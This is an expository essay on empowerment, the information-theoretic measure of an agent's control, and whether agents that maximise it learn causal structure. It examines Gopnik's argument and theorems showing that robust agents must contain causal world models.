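# Empowerment and causal learning: whether agents that maximise their own control learn causal structure, and what follows for AI design

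## What empowerment and causal models are

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a child or a robot. Because the measure needs no external task or goal, a designer can use it as a reward and leave the agent to seek situations in which it has more control. A causal model represents which things directly affect which others, well enough to predict what happens when someone intervenes to change one of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues hold that gaining control and learning causes go together. If they are right, an agent rewarded only for control would also learn what causes what. Whether it would depends largely on what "control" means, because the word covers several quantities, and an agent can increase one without increasing the others.

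Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the measure in two papers in 2005. In *Empowerment*, they wanted a utility function that a designer would not have to rewrite for every task. Sugar concentration might serve for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person, and they argued that more of any of these means more options. The companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, reduces the idea to a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a long introduction to the first eight years of work, begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but they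 acknowledge that nobody has yet made a conclusive case for this.

### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment measures an agent's control by the distinguishable outcomes it can bring about, counting unreliable outcomes for less. The number of actions available is a poor measure of control because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent could have a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. That agent has no control, while one that can reliably produce either of two states it can tell apart has a choice between two outcomes. The formal definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Here the agent's action is the message, the environment is the channel, and the agent's later observation is what is received. Empowerment is the most information that this channel can carry.

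The building block is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin has 1 bit of it and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads the two terms as two demands on an agent: a wide range of outcomes overall, and a predictable outcome for each action.

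Mutual information also depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any choice of probabilities can give. One-step empowerment in a state s is the capacity of the line from action to outcome:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the agent's possible actions. S′ may be the next state of the world or, as in the 2005 papers, only what the agent's sensors register of it.

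Suppose a lamp has a dial with four positions, each of which reliably gives a different brightness. If the agent picks each position a quarter of the time, the brightness has 2 bits of entropy before the position is known and none afterwards, so empowerment is 2 bits. An ordinary on-off switch gives 1 bit. Salge and colleagues show that in any world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. If the four-position dial instead produced a random brightness at every turn, the outcomes would be just as varied, but empowerment would be 0 because knowing the position would remove none of the uncertainty.

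Occasional errors reduce empowerment by more than their frequency suggests. If a two-way switch gives the wrong result 10% of the time and the agent uses both positions equally often, the lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the switch's position leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 0.53 bits, and a 10% error rate has removed nearly half the control. As the error rate rises further, empowerment falls to 0 at 50% and then rises again. A switch that always gives the wrong result provides 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a perfect one, because its position still fully determines the lamp's state.

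With many actions and noisy outcomes, the maximum has no such simple form. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure, finds it by repeatedly adjusting p(a), but in large worlds learning algorithms can only approximate it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that for continuous actions without noise the mutual information can be infinite, so someone has to choose the smallest difference that counts.

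Empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent might do because its actual behaviour may not show how much control it has. If an agent likes light and always leaves the lamp on, the mutual information between its behaviour and the lamp is zero, even though it could turn the lamp off at any time. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call the maximum potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the number of bits that one particular way of behaving transmits to future states. An agent that turns a perfect switch on nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment and 1 bit of potential empowerment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow an example from Polani in which a footballer could send the ball to many places but, wanting to score in front of an open goal, will send it to only one.

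Taking the maximum also affects how the agent behaves. An agent rewarded for the information in the actions it actually takes would have to keep flicking the switch at random. With the maximum inside the formula, the agent has a reason to walk over to the lamp but no reason to flick the switch once it gets there.

In n-step empowerment, which covers longer horizons, the message is a sequence of n actions and the signal is the state after the last one. If the dial is replaced with two buttons that move the lamp one level up or down, and the agent can also do nothing, then from the lowest level it can reach two levels in one step (1 bit), three in two steps (1.58 bits) and all four in three steps (2 bits). Klyubin and colleagues made the same calculation for an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, which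 gives 5.93 bits wherever it stands. An immovable box blocks some paths and so lowers the value nearby, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it, to a maximum of 7.79 bits, because the agent can change the box's position as well as its own. But if the agent's sensors do not register the pushable box, the value returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, because empowerment counts only the effects that the agent can perceive.

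### What the agent knows and what it can do

The formula takes the probability of each outcome after each action as given and has no term for the agent's beliefs. The result is true empowerment if those probabilities describe how the lamp really responds, and estimated empowerment if they come from the agent's own model of the lamp, right or wrong. An agent can compute only estimated empowerment for itself. Achievable control is a separate quantity that measures how reliably the agent can bring about an outcome it has chosen, given what it knows.

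Suppose the agent picks one of the four brightness levels as its target, each equally likely, and tries to produce it. If the agent believes the dial is useless, it turns the dial to a random position.

| The dial, and what the agent believes | True empowerment | Estimated empowerment | How often it hits the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works; the agent's model is correct | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
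| Works; the agent believes the results are random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Gives random results; the agent believes it works | 0 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Works; the agent has the scale backwards | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

With the backwards scale, both empowerment figures are at their maximum even though the agent never gets the brightness it wants, and correcting its mistake would raise neither figure. Mutual information depends only on whether different actions lead to different outcomes, so swapping the labels on the outcomes does not change it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows more generally that a relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged but reduces the decoder's success rate at recovering the message to zero. An agent with a backwards scale might still discover its error, since fitting a model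 to data tends to expose such mistakes, but its reward would give it no reason to look for them.

Terminology in this field is not settled. Wilson and colleagues call a value "objective" if it comes from the real environment and "subjective" if it comes from the agent's beliefs. They reserve "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do, which is close to achievable control, but concede that they have no operational definition of the term.

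The agent's knowledge affects the calculation only through what it can tell about its current state. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether a two-way switch works normally or in reverse. On any given morning the switch controls the lamp perfectly, so true empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that cannot tell which way the switch is working has to average over both cases. On that average, "up" and "down" each light the lamp half the time, so its estimate is 0 bits. If an indicator shows the day's arrangement, the estimate rises to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report a general inequality, which they credit to Capdepuy: average empowerment with no knowledge of the current state is never higher than with partial knowledge, which in turn is never higher than with full knowledge.

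The agent could also control the lamp without the indicator if it can observe the lamp between actions. It puts the switch up, sees whether the lamp lights, and flips the switch if the result is wrong. Standard n-step empowerment doesn't count this strategy because it requires the agent to fix the whole sequence of actions in advance (open loop). Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed, which raises the two-step value to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios, but with the unreliable mornings it is the full 1 bit. Without the indicator, the agent can control the lamp only by running this small experiment. Ji and colleagues chose the closed-loop version, arguing that it measures what an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns from reward by trial and error) can do.

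### Seeing and doing

An experiment of that kind gives information that observation may not. A causal graph is the standard way to make this difference exact. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another marks a direct effect. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses a garden sprinkler as an example. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness makes it slippery. There is no arrow from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects it only through rain, the sprinkler and wetness. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from random disturbances.

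An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. For example, do(sprinkler = on) replaces the equation that determined the sprinkler's state with "sprinkler = on" and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from season to sprinkler.

In an invented example, half of all days fall in a dry season, when it rains on 10% of days and the sprinkler runs on 90%. In the wet season, it rains on 60% of days and the sprinkler runs on 10%. Somebody who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, and should put the chance of rain at 15%. Somebody who turns it on without regard to the season learns nothing about the season by doing so, and should put the chance of rain at 35%, the average over all days.

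A world model is any internal model that predicts how the environment changes. One that had learned only from watching this garden would answer 15% in both cases. That forecast is good for an observer but wrong for an agent that controls the tap, and the agent might conclude that sprinklers prevent rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model must also predict the effects of interventions.

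Empowerment measures the effects of an agent's interventions. Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is the same from A to S′ as from S′ to A, so it doesn't show causal direction, whereas channel capacity assumes complete control over the input. Salge and colleagues add that the probabilities in the formula must be those that hold when the agent intervenes. Observational records can supply them only if one can rule out common causes and reverse influence, which isn't possible in the garden example. If the agent there treated the observed chances of rain (15% with the sprinkler on, 55% with it off) as the effects of its own actions, it would calculate that it had about 0.13 bits of control over the weather, when its true empowerment is zero.

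An agent that acts freely can still mistake a correlation for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure drives both. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand, the correlation should vanish. But if the experimenter first looks at the air pressure and freely chooses a matching position, the correlation survives, even though the needle still doesn't cause storms. A drug trial can fail in a different way, if being given the pill makes patients feel better although the drug does nothing. A proper intervention therefore has to be "surgical", meaning that any change it makes in the effect must come through the variable it sets. To meet this standard, a learning agent has to vary its actions independently of the circumstances, for example by watering in both wet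 and dry seasons, or track the circumstances and allow for them.

To compute its empowerment exactly, an agent needs only the part of the causal graph that describes how its own actions affect its later observations. The agent at the tap needs to know that opening the tap makes the pavement slippery, but not that the season affects the rain or that the pavement is slippery because it is wet.

### Rewards for control and rewards for learning

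A designer who wants an agent to learn causes could reward learning directly. Empowerment is one of several intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own actions, observations or learning, without an external task. Ji and colleagues list curiosity, novelty, information gain and prediction error as the main alternatives in earlier work. A novelty reward encourages observations that the agent has rarely or never made. A prediction-error reward encourages surprise, the gap between what the agent expected and what it observed. Information gain rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain about how the world works.

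Rewards for surprise and novelty share a weakness called the noisy-TV problem. If the agent's maze contains a television showing random static, every frame is new and unpredictable, so the agent keeps earning reward by watching and never leaves. Rewarding information gain avoids this, at least in principle. Once the agent has worked out that the static is random, it learns nothing more about how the world works from further frames and gets no reward for watching them. Salge and colleagues credit artificial curiosity, an early scheme of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, with similarly steering the agent away from both what is fully predictable and what is unpredictably random.

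An agent that seeks true empowerment has no reason to watch static either, because static, like the random dial, gives it 0 bits. An agent that relies on estimated empowerment can still be misled. If it presses two buttons once each and a coin toss decides each result, it will see two different results half the time, and a model that only counted frequencies would then estimate a full bit of control. A television with a working remote control would attract even an agent that seeks true empowerment, because a thousand distinguishable channels are worth about 10 bits, five times as much as the dimmer, however pointless the programmes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can obtain high empowerment by disturbing controllable but meaningless variables, so they restrict by hand the variables they use to compute it.

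The two kinds of reward can still agree. Wilson and colleagues worked through a small maze in which cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability and an electric shock lies on the other side. Going left or right traps the agent there. A third action, visiting a cue, reveals where the cheese is. At the start the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right offer the same even gamble and count as a single option beside the cue. In either trap it has 0 bits. After the cue all three actions have distinct, predictable results, and it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected information gain is 1 bit for the cue and 0 for either arm, which Wilson and colleagues treat as a mere coin toss. (That zero depends on how they set up the hidden states. An agent that kept track of the cheese's position would learn it just as surely by walking into an arm.)

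Their agent went to the cue to get information, and gained more control as a result. An agent that moved to wherever its empowerment would be highest would have made the same choice. But this maze is so small that the only way to gain control is to learn something, and the agent starts with a correct model of how the maze works. Salge and colleagues do not expect the two strategies to agree in general. They write that empowerment is not designed for exploration. It identifies good places to be once the agent knows the local dynamics, and an agent can score highly on it while barely understanding its world.

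## The argument that control and causal knowledge grow together

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), Gopnik argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase its empowerment, and that an agent that increases its empowerment will arrive at a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gopnik, restates the claim and adds experiments with children and adults. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adopts the same two-way link as a hypothesis for building agents.

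Gopnik wants to combine two incomplete research traditions. In the first, a learner compares possible causal graphs with the data to find the one that most probably produced them. Children's causal judgements fit this account well, but there are too many graphs for a real learner to search. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten allow more than four billion billion. The account also gives little guidance on which experiments a learner should try. The second tradition, reinforcement learning, focuses on action, but its agents normally learn only which of their own actions lead to reward. Gopnik suggests that a child who looked for actions with varied and reliable effects could learn causal arrows one at a time ("this moves that") and combine them later, without searching through all the graphs.

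Her argument rests on three premises, which she does not number herself:

1. X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would change Y.
2. An agent has high empowerment where varying its action reliably varies the outcome.
3. An agent's deliberate actions usually qualify as interventions.

She draws two conclusions from them:

- **A.** A more accurate causal model necessarily raises the agent's empowerment.
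- **B.** Raising the agent's empowerment yields a more accurate causal model, though perhaps an implicit one.

The premises support a connection between control and causation. If an agent can reliably vary an outcome by varying its action, then its action causes that outcome. But both conclusions are about what the agent knows, which none of the premises covers.

### Causes as handles

The first premise has a long history in philosophy. The rough idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. Philosophers have disagreed about whether this explains what causation is or only describes something true of it.

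Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended the more ambitious view, an agency theory of causation, in 1993. They compared causes to colours. On one familiar account, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so the concept of red refers to how people see. Menzies and Price held that the concept of a cause similarly refers to how people act, because a cause is something an agent could use to bring about its effect. On this theory, control is part of what "cause" means, which would support Gopnik's view.

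The standard objection is that the theory is circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) reviews the reply he and Menzies gave. They argued that people learn what "bringing about" means without a definition, from their own early experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as they can learn what "looks red" means by being shown tomatoes. Price now prefers to explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms, rather than to define causation. The theorist may then describe these creatures' actions in causal language, provided the creatures can act without it. This version fits Gopnik's "implicit" models, since an infant could exploit a causal relation long before having the concept of a cause.

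Price also lists the objection that an agency theory cannot handle events beyond anyone's control, such as the earth's movement around the sun, which causes the seasons. James Woodward's interventionism, the account that Gopnik and Yiu and colleagues build on, avoids that difficulty by defining an intervention by its place in the causal structure, so a natural event can qualify as well as a human act. The definition uses causal terms, but this circularity is harmless because Woodward isn't trying to reduce causation to anything else. On his account, however, causes have no built-in connection to what a particular agent can control, so Gopnik has to argue for that connection.

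She does so partly by questioning whether causal structure exists independently of agents. When the visual system works out the shape of a room from an image on the retina, the room has a shape regardless of who is looking. Gopnik doubts that causation works like that, and cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's causal pluralism. On his view, the collision of billiard balls, the effect of a belief on behaviour and the relations described by relativistic physics are very different, and what they have in common is that they support interventions. If so, a learner looking for causes can only look for relations that support interventions. This may be right about what causal relations are, but it doesn't make them depend on the learner. Whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, doesn't depend on who can remove it from the water supply.

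### Control in bits and causal influence in bits

The second and third premises are easiest to test together, with an invented example. Half of a doctor's patients are severely ill and the rest mildly ill. Without treatment, 20% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild ones recover, and a drug raises each recovery rate by ten percentage points. The doctor judges severity by eye, without recording it, and gives the drug to nine in ten severe cases and one in ten mild ones.

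Of the patients who get the drug, 36% recover, compared with 74% of those who don't get it. Anyone who learned only from the doctor's actions and their outcomes would conclude that the drug is harmful. If the doctor instead tossed a coin to decide who gets the drug, 60% of those who got it would recover, compared with 50% of those who didn't.

The mutual information between treatment and recovery is about 0.11 bits in the doctor's ordinary practice, but only about 0.007 bits when a coin toss decides the treatment. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2008), Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani measure causal influence by the mutual information under interventions such as the coin toss. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity is positive only if there is a causal effect. Paul Griffiths and colleagues use much the same quantity in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015) to express how finely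 a cause determines its effect. By this measure, a dimmer is a more specific cause of brightness than an on-off switch.

Any such measure also requires choosing how often to set the cause to each value. Using the frequencies found in practice measures the cause's actual influence, while using equal frequencies comes closer to measuring its potential influence. Empowerment goes further towards potential influence because it uses the frequencies that maximise the measure.

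These measures support the second premise in one direction. If an agent sets its actions independently and they carry information about an outcome, they cause that outcome. But a real cause can carry almost no information. The drug saves one patient in ten but carries only 0.007 bits. The switch that a coin toss reverses on some mornings causes the lamp to light every day, but carries 0 bits for someone who can't tell whether it has been reversed. An agent that maximised bits would pass over weak causes and causes whose effect depends on something it can't see, both of which are common in medicine.

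Agents also respond to what they observe, which makes it harder to tell their influence on the world from the world's influence on them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore use directed information, an older measure designed for two-way exchanges:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Directed information measures, at each step i, how much the actions so far reveal about the new observation beyond what earlier observations revealed, and adds up these amounts. Suppose a coin toss sets a lamp at each of ten steps, and an agent always presses the button that matches the lamp's previous state. The ten presses and the ten lamp states share 9 bits of mutual information, but the directed information from presses to lamp is zero, because all the influence runs from the lamp to the presses. Conditioning on the past removes the effect of common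 causes that appear in the record, but not of unrecorded ones, such as how ill the doctor's patients were.

So the third premise fails for the doctor. Yiu and colleagues list the conditions for an ideal intervention, including that it comes from outside the causal system, and claim only that intentional actions meet these conditions in many circumstances. The doctor's decisions don't, because they depend on severity, which also affects recovery.

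The exceptions matter more than "in many circumstances" suggests, because skilled action is mostly a response to circumstances. A novice who tries things at random unintentionally runs a clean experiment, while an expert who always does what the situation calls for produces much worse data. So the better an agent becomes at using its control, the less it can learn about causes from its ordinary behaviour.

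### From causal knowledge to control

Whether a better causal model raises empowerment depends on which quantity one means. True empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's model, so an agent that discovers it has a dimmer's scale backwards gains a great deal of achievable control but no true empowerment. Estimated empowerment can fall as the model improves, for example when an agent learns that its dial gives random results.

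Gopnik's first conclusion is most plausible for achievable control, but even there "necessarily" is too strong. Suppose a cook believes that bread bakes best at 200 degrees, when the right temperature is 220, and doesn't know that her oven runs 20 degrees hotter than its dial. Her bread comes out well because the two mistakes cancel out. She then reads the correct temperature in a book, sets the dial to 220, and burns the loaf at 240. Her control has got worse even though her model has become more accurate. A model that is right about everything between the action and the outcome can't fail in this way, but learners mostly correct one mistake at a time.

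Some causal knowledge does not help an agent control anything. A harbour pilot who knows that the moon causes the tides still cannot change them. The pilot can gain more control over the ship by timing departures to suit the tides, but this requires only a tide table, which forecasts the tides without giving their cause.

Gopnik writes that to say the moon causes the tides is to say that they would change if we could move the moon. The intervention has to be conceivable, even if nobody could carry it out, and she adds that this requirement separates causal relations from logical and geometric ones. This is a good answer to the objection that interventionism leaves out causes beyond human reach, but it doesn't bring those causes under an agent's control. Empowerment depends on the actions an agent has, and no agent can move the moon. If imaginary interventions counted, empowerment would measure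 how strongly one part of the world affects another, as Ay and Polani's measure does, and would no longer measure an agent's control.

Yiu and colleagues have a better reply, which emphasises empowerment *gain*. They complain that reinforcement learning treats empowerment as a property of places, so an agent can get more only by moving somewhere with more options. They think building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment, because science makes engineering possible. This is hard to dispute over a long enough period. People who understood how gases expand built engines, which increased their true empowerment by letting them do things nobody could do before. But the knowledge had this effect through what people built. The first conclusion is therefore a claim about what knowledge usually leads to, and it can fail if the agent lacks the materials, the time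 or a reason to use what it knows.

### From control to causal knowledge

The second conclusion matters more to anyone who hopes that rewarding control will produce an agent that understands its world, but it has some simple counterexamples. A toddler gains empowerment without learning anything when a parent carries them from an empty corner to a shelf of toys. A driver who switches to a more powerful car also gains empowerment without learning any more about engines.

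Habit is a less clear case of control without causal knowledge. Yiu and colleagues begin their paper with Francis Bacon's remark that "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced." Bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, but Gopnik could fairly answer that they did know a cause. They had learned, by acting and seeing what happened, that adding some of yesterday's dough makes today's dough rise.

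The strength of this answer depends on what "implicit" means. If any disposition that reliably produces an outcome counts as an implicit causal model, then a thermostat has such a model of the heating system, and the second conclusion is true by definition. A stricter reading would require the model to predict the results of interventions the agent has not tried. A baker with that kind of model would expect very hot water to ruin the dough without having tried it. On this reading the conclusion is a substantial claim, but the three premises do not establish it. They imply only that the agent learns how its actions relate to outcomes, and two different causal graphs can produce the same relation.

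The argument also depends on which definition of empowerment it uses. Gopnik describes an agent that is rewarded when variation in its actions leads to matching variation in outcomes, and that earns more reward by varying its actions widely. Such an agent would experiment by repeatedly trying the dial at different positions, and the results would be the data a causal learner needs. But empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it gives an agent no reason to use the options it has. Gopnik's description instead fits effective empowerment, and her second conclusion is much more plausible for that measure.

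Even then, an agent has less incentive to experiment as it succeeds. Once it has found the television with a thousand channels, it can keep changing channels for reward indefinitely, and it will never get as much from investigating a switch.

### Learning the world and remaking it

Gopnik's most original reply to such worries is that an agent can gain control in two ways. It can change its mind to fit the world, as a scientist does, or change the world to fit its mind, as an engineer does. Gopnik is applying to empowerment the philosophical idea that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

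She argues that in the engineering cases people create causal relations as well as discovering them. Before anyone built a car, there was no relation between pressing a pedal and accelerating. A stick on the forest floor has no causal relation to fetching toys until a toddler uses it to reach one. A single email saying that class starts at four in room 100 can bring a hundred people to the same place at the same time, because they share conventions about classes and emails.

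This supports the first conclusion by explaining how knowledge can increase true empowerment, but it is awkward for the second. The engineer who designs the pedal needs a causal model of the car, but because the pedal is easy to use, every later driver gets the control without needing the model. Changing the world can also remove something an agent would otherwise have had to understand. A farmer who drains a marsh gains control over the land and no longer needs to know how the marsh worked.

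Yiu and colleagues nevertheless think the two directions reinforce each other, because a better model gives more control, and using that control reveals more causal structure. A theorem of Abel and colleagues seems at first to conflict with this. They define an agent's plasticity as the information that its observations carry into its later actions, the mirror image of empowerment, and prove that the sum of the two over the same period can't exceed a fixed limit. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is about one bit per step, so an agent can't maximise both at once.

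They illustrate the conflict between plasticity and empowerment with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does. The lever has more influence over the light in each successive room, until it completely determines the light in the last. Plasticity is highest in the first room and empowerment is highest in the last.

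The theorem doesn't refute Yiu and colleagues, because plasticity is a poor measure of learning. A mouse that responded to every flash of a random light would have maximum plasticity but learn nothing about causes. The theorem does rule out an agent that maximises both plasticity and empowerment at the same moment. But Abel and colleagues note that the conflict applies only within a single interval, so an agent could alternate between being influenced and having influence. Yiu and colleagues describe human learners similarly, as going back and forth between building models and acting.

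### The missing formal link

Yiu and colleagues concede that neither causal graphs nor reinforcement learning fully captures the connection between control and causal knowledge. Interventions on a causal graph come from outside it, so the formalism cannot represent a learner that uses its current model to choose its next experiment, as people do. Reinforcement learning describes in detail how an agent chooses actions, but Yiu and colleagues find that it usually has no formal mechanism for building a causal model from those actions. They write that a bridge between the two "would be very desirable".

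One attempt to link control to causal knowledge applies empowerment to the agent's own knowledge. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) call this representational empowerment in *Agent-centric learning*. The input to the channel is an edit to the agent's store of concepts, such as combining two or deleting one, and the output is the resulting store. They illustrate the idea with the video game Minecraft. An agent that maximises control over its surroundings might build a wooden fortress perfectly suited to its forest, but the fortress would be no use if the agent moved to a desert. An agent that had built up knowledge of materials and techniques could make a new shelter wherever it went.

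The inward version has its own gap, since its definition doesn't require the knowledge to be true. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) point out that if each of n edits reliably produces a different representation, the channel carries log n bits even when all the representations lead to the same behaviour. To exclude such cases, they look at which goals the agent achieves when it plans with the edited model and carries out the plan. This makes the measure depend on the world again, but through something very like achievable control.

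Dai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated learners facing causal graphs of ten variables, parts of which appeared in each task. At every step the learner chose how finely to observe the variables and where to intervene, with 1,000 interventions per task. The graphs it recovered were scored from 0 to 1, counting both missed and invented arrows. On new tasks, learners that used ordinary empowerment for both choices scored 0.12, while learners that chose at random scored 0.37. Learners using ordinary empowerment always favoured the finest observations, even where these were less reliable, because more distinguishable values look like more control. When learners used representational empowerment to choose how finely to observe and ordinary empowerment only to choose where to intervene, the score rose to 0.70. Replacing ordinary empowerment with random interventions lowered it to 0.51. So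 seeking control helped these learners find causes, but only when a different criterion determined what they represented. All the learners were also given a Bayesian method for inferring causal graphs from observations, so they did not have to acquire that ability by seeking control.

### What survives of each conclusion

Causal knowledge brings control under certain conditions. If an agent has a correct model of how its available actions affect the outcomes it might want, and uses that model to choose, no other model would give it more achievable control. But its true empowerment rises only if it acts on the knowledge, such as by moving to a better position or building a tool. Partial improvements to the model usually help, but are not guaranteed to.

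The claim that control brings causal knowledge still holds for an agent that gains achievable control through its own trial and error. If it varies its actions independently of the circumstances and keeps the ones that work, it will come to embody some facts about which of its actions produce which outcomes. These are causal facts that a learner who only watched might never get. They need not include why the actions work, or anything about causes that the agent's actions don't affect.

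## What theorems show about the knowledge capable agents must have

Several recent theorems prove that any agent that performs well enough must have a model of its world, and some prove that the model must be causal. These theorems seem to guarantee more causal knowledge than trial and error does. But they support Gopnik's second conclusion, that control brings causal knowledge, only if an agent that seeks control also has to perform well in the sense they require.

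The idea goes back to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title claims more than they proved. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that Conant and Ashby showed only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response may even be the same in every state. For example, if it is always best to keep a boiler's valve closed, a valve that is stuck closed counts as a model of the boiler.

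Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal version. They conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means a causal model. This sounds very close to Gopnik's claim, but how close it is depends largely on what "robust" means.

### Coping with changes to the world

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts about the world, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a decision given what it observes. A policy's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best policy's.

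In the earlier example, air pressure drives both a barometer's needle and storms. A forecaster looks at the needle, predicts "storm" or "no storm", and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

A distribution shift is a change in the world that alters how often things happen. The shifts in this theorem are interventions that somebody makes on a variable without regard to the values of the others. Somebody might fix the needle at "low", or reverse it so that low pressure shows as high. A shift can also be a mixture, in which a random draw decides which intervention takes place. The forecaster knows what the shift is but has no chance to practise under it. (Knowing the shift makes her task easier, so any knowledge she needs in this case she would also need if she had to work out the shift for herself.)

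A forecaster who has learned only that low barometer readings go with storms will do well until somebody moves the needle. To keep forecasting well after that, she has to know that the needle doesn't cause storms. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that if an agent has the best policy for every mixture of interventions on every variable, then an observer could use its decisions to reconstruct the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its utility, along with the probabilities. The observer needs to know only what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

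The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that low pressure brings a storm 80% of the time, and that the forecaster can't see the barometer and has only a description of the shift. If somebody holds the pressure low, she forecasts a storm. If somebody holds it low with probability q and otherwise prevents the storm, the chance of a storm is 0.8q, and she should switch to "no storm" once q falls below 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 80% figure can vary q, see her switch at 0.625, and recover the figure by dividing 0.5 by 0.625. Repeating this with the pressure held high gives a different probability, so pressure affects storms. The probability is the same whether the needle is held low or high, so the needle doesn't affect them.

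An observer learns less from an imperfect forecaster. If her regret can be as high as 0.04, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.65, so the observer can only place the true figure between 77% and 83%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. An observer may miss a causal effect weaker than this error. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a policy with small regret under any of these shifts.

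The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, which leaves out some finely balanced ones. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies without changing its average. An agent that cares only about the average would not need to know about that variable.

The theorem's assumption is close to its conclusion, since responding correctly to every intervention is much of what it means to have a causal model. Richens himself, with Abel and colleagues (2025), describes assuming low regret under interventions as "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with", in a footnote to *General agents contain world models* about a different way of detecting world models. The theorem is still informative. Although the forecaster only decides whether to announce a storm, her decisions reveal how all the variables that bear on her score affect one another, including variables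 she can't observe.

Saying that she "must have learned" a causal model means that her policy contains enough information to answer any question about interventions that the causal model could answer. She may store that information in any form, but she also needs a way to get it. If her training data fit two causal graphs equally well, and the graphs call for different forecasts after some shift, then no method of training on those data can guarantee that she'll forecast well after that shift. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions.

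The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that its utility depends on, just as the forecaster's decision doesn't affect the weather. This excludes most agents with meaningful control over their environment. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents that act on their environment, such as a factory robot that moves about and transforms products.

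### Pursuing many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if its goals change but the world stays the same. Their agent takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. More complex goals combine these into a sequence or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, step by step, or else find an engineer". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

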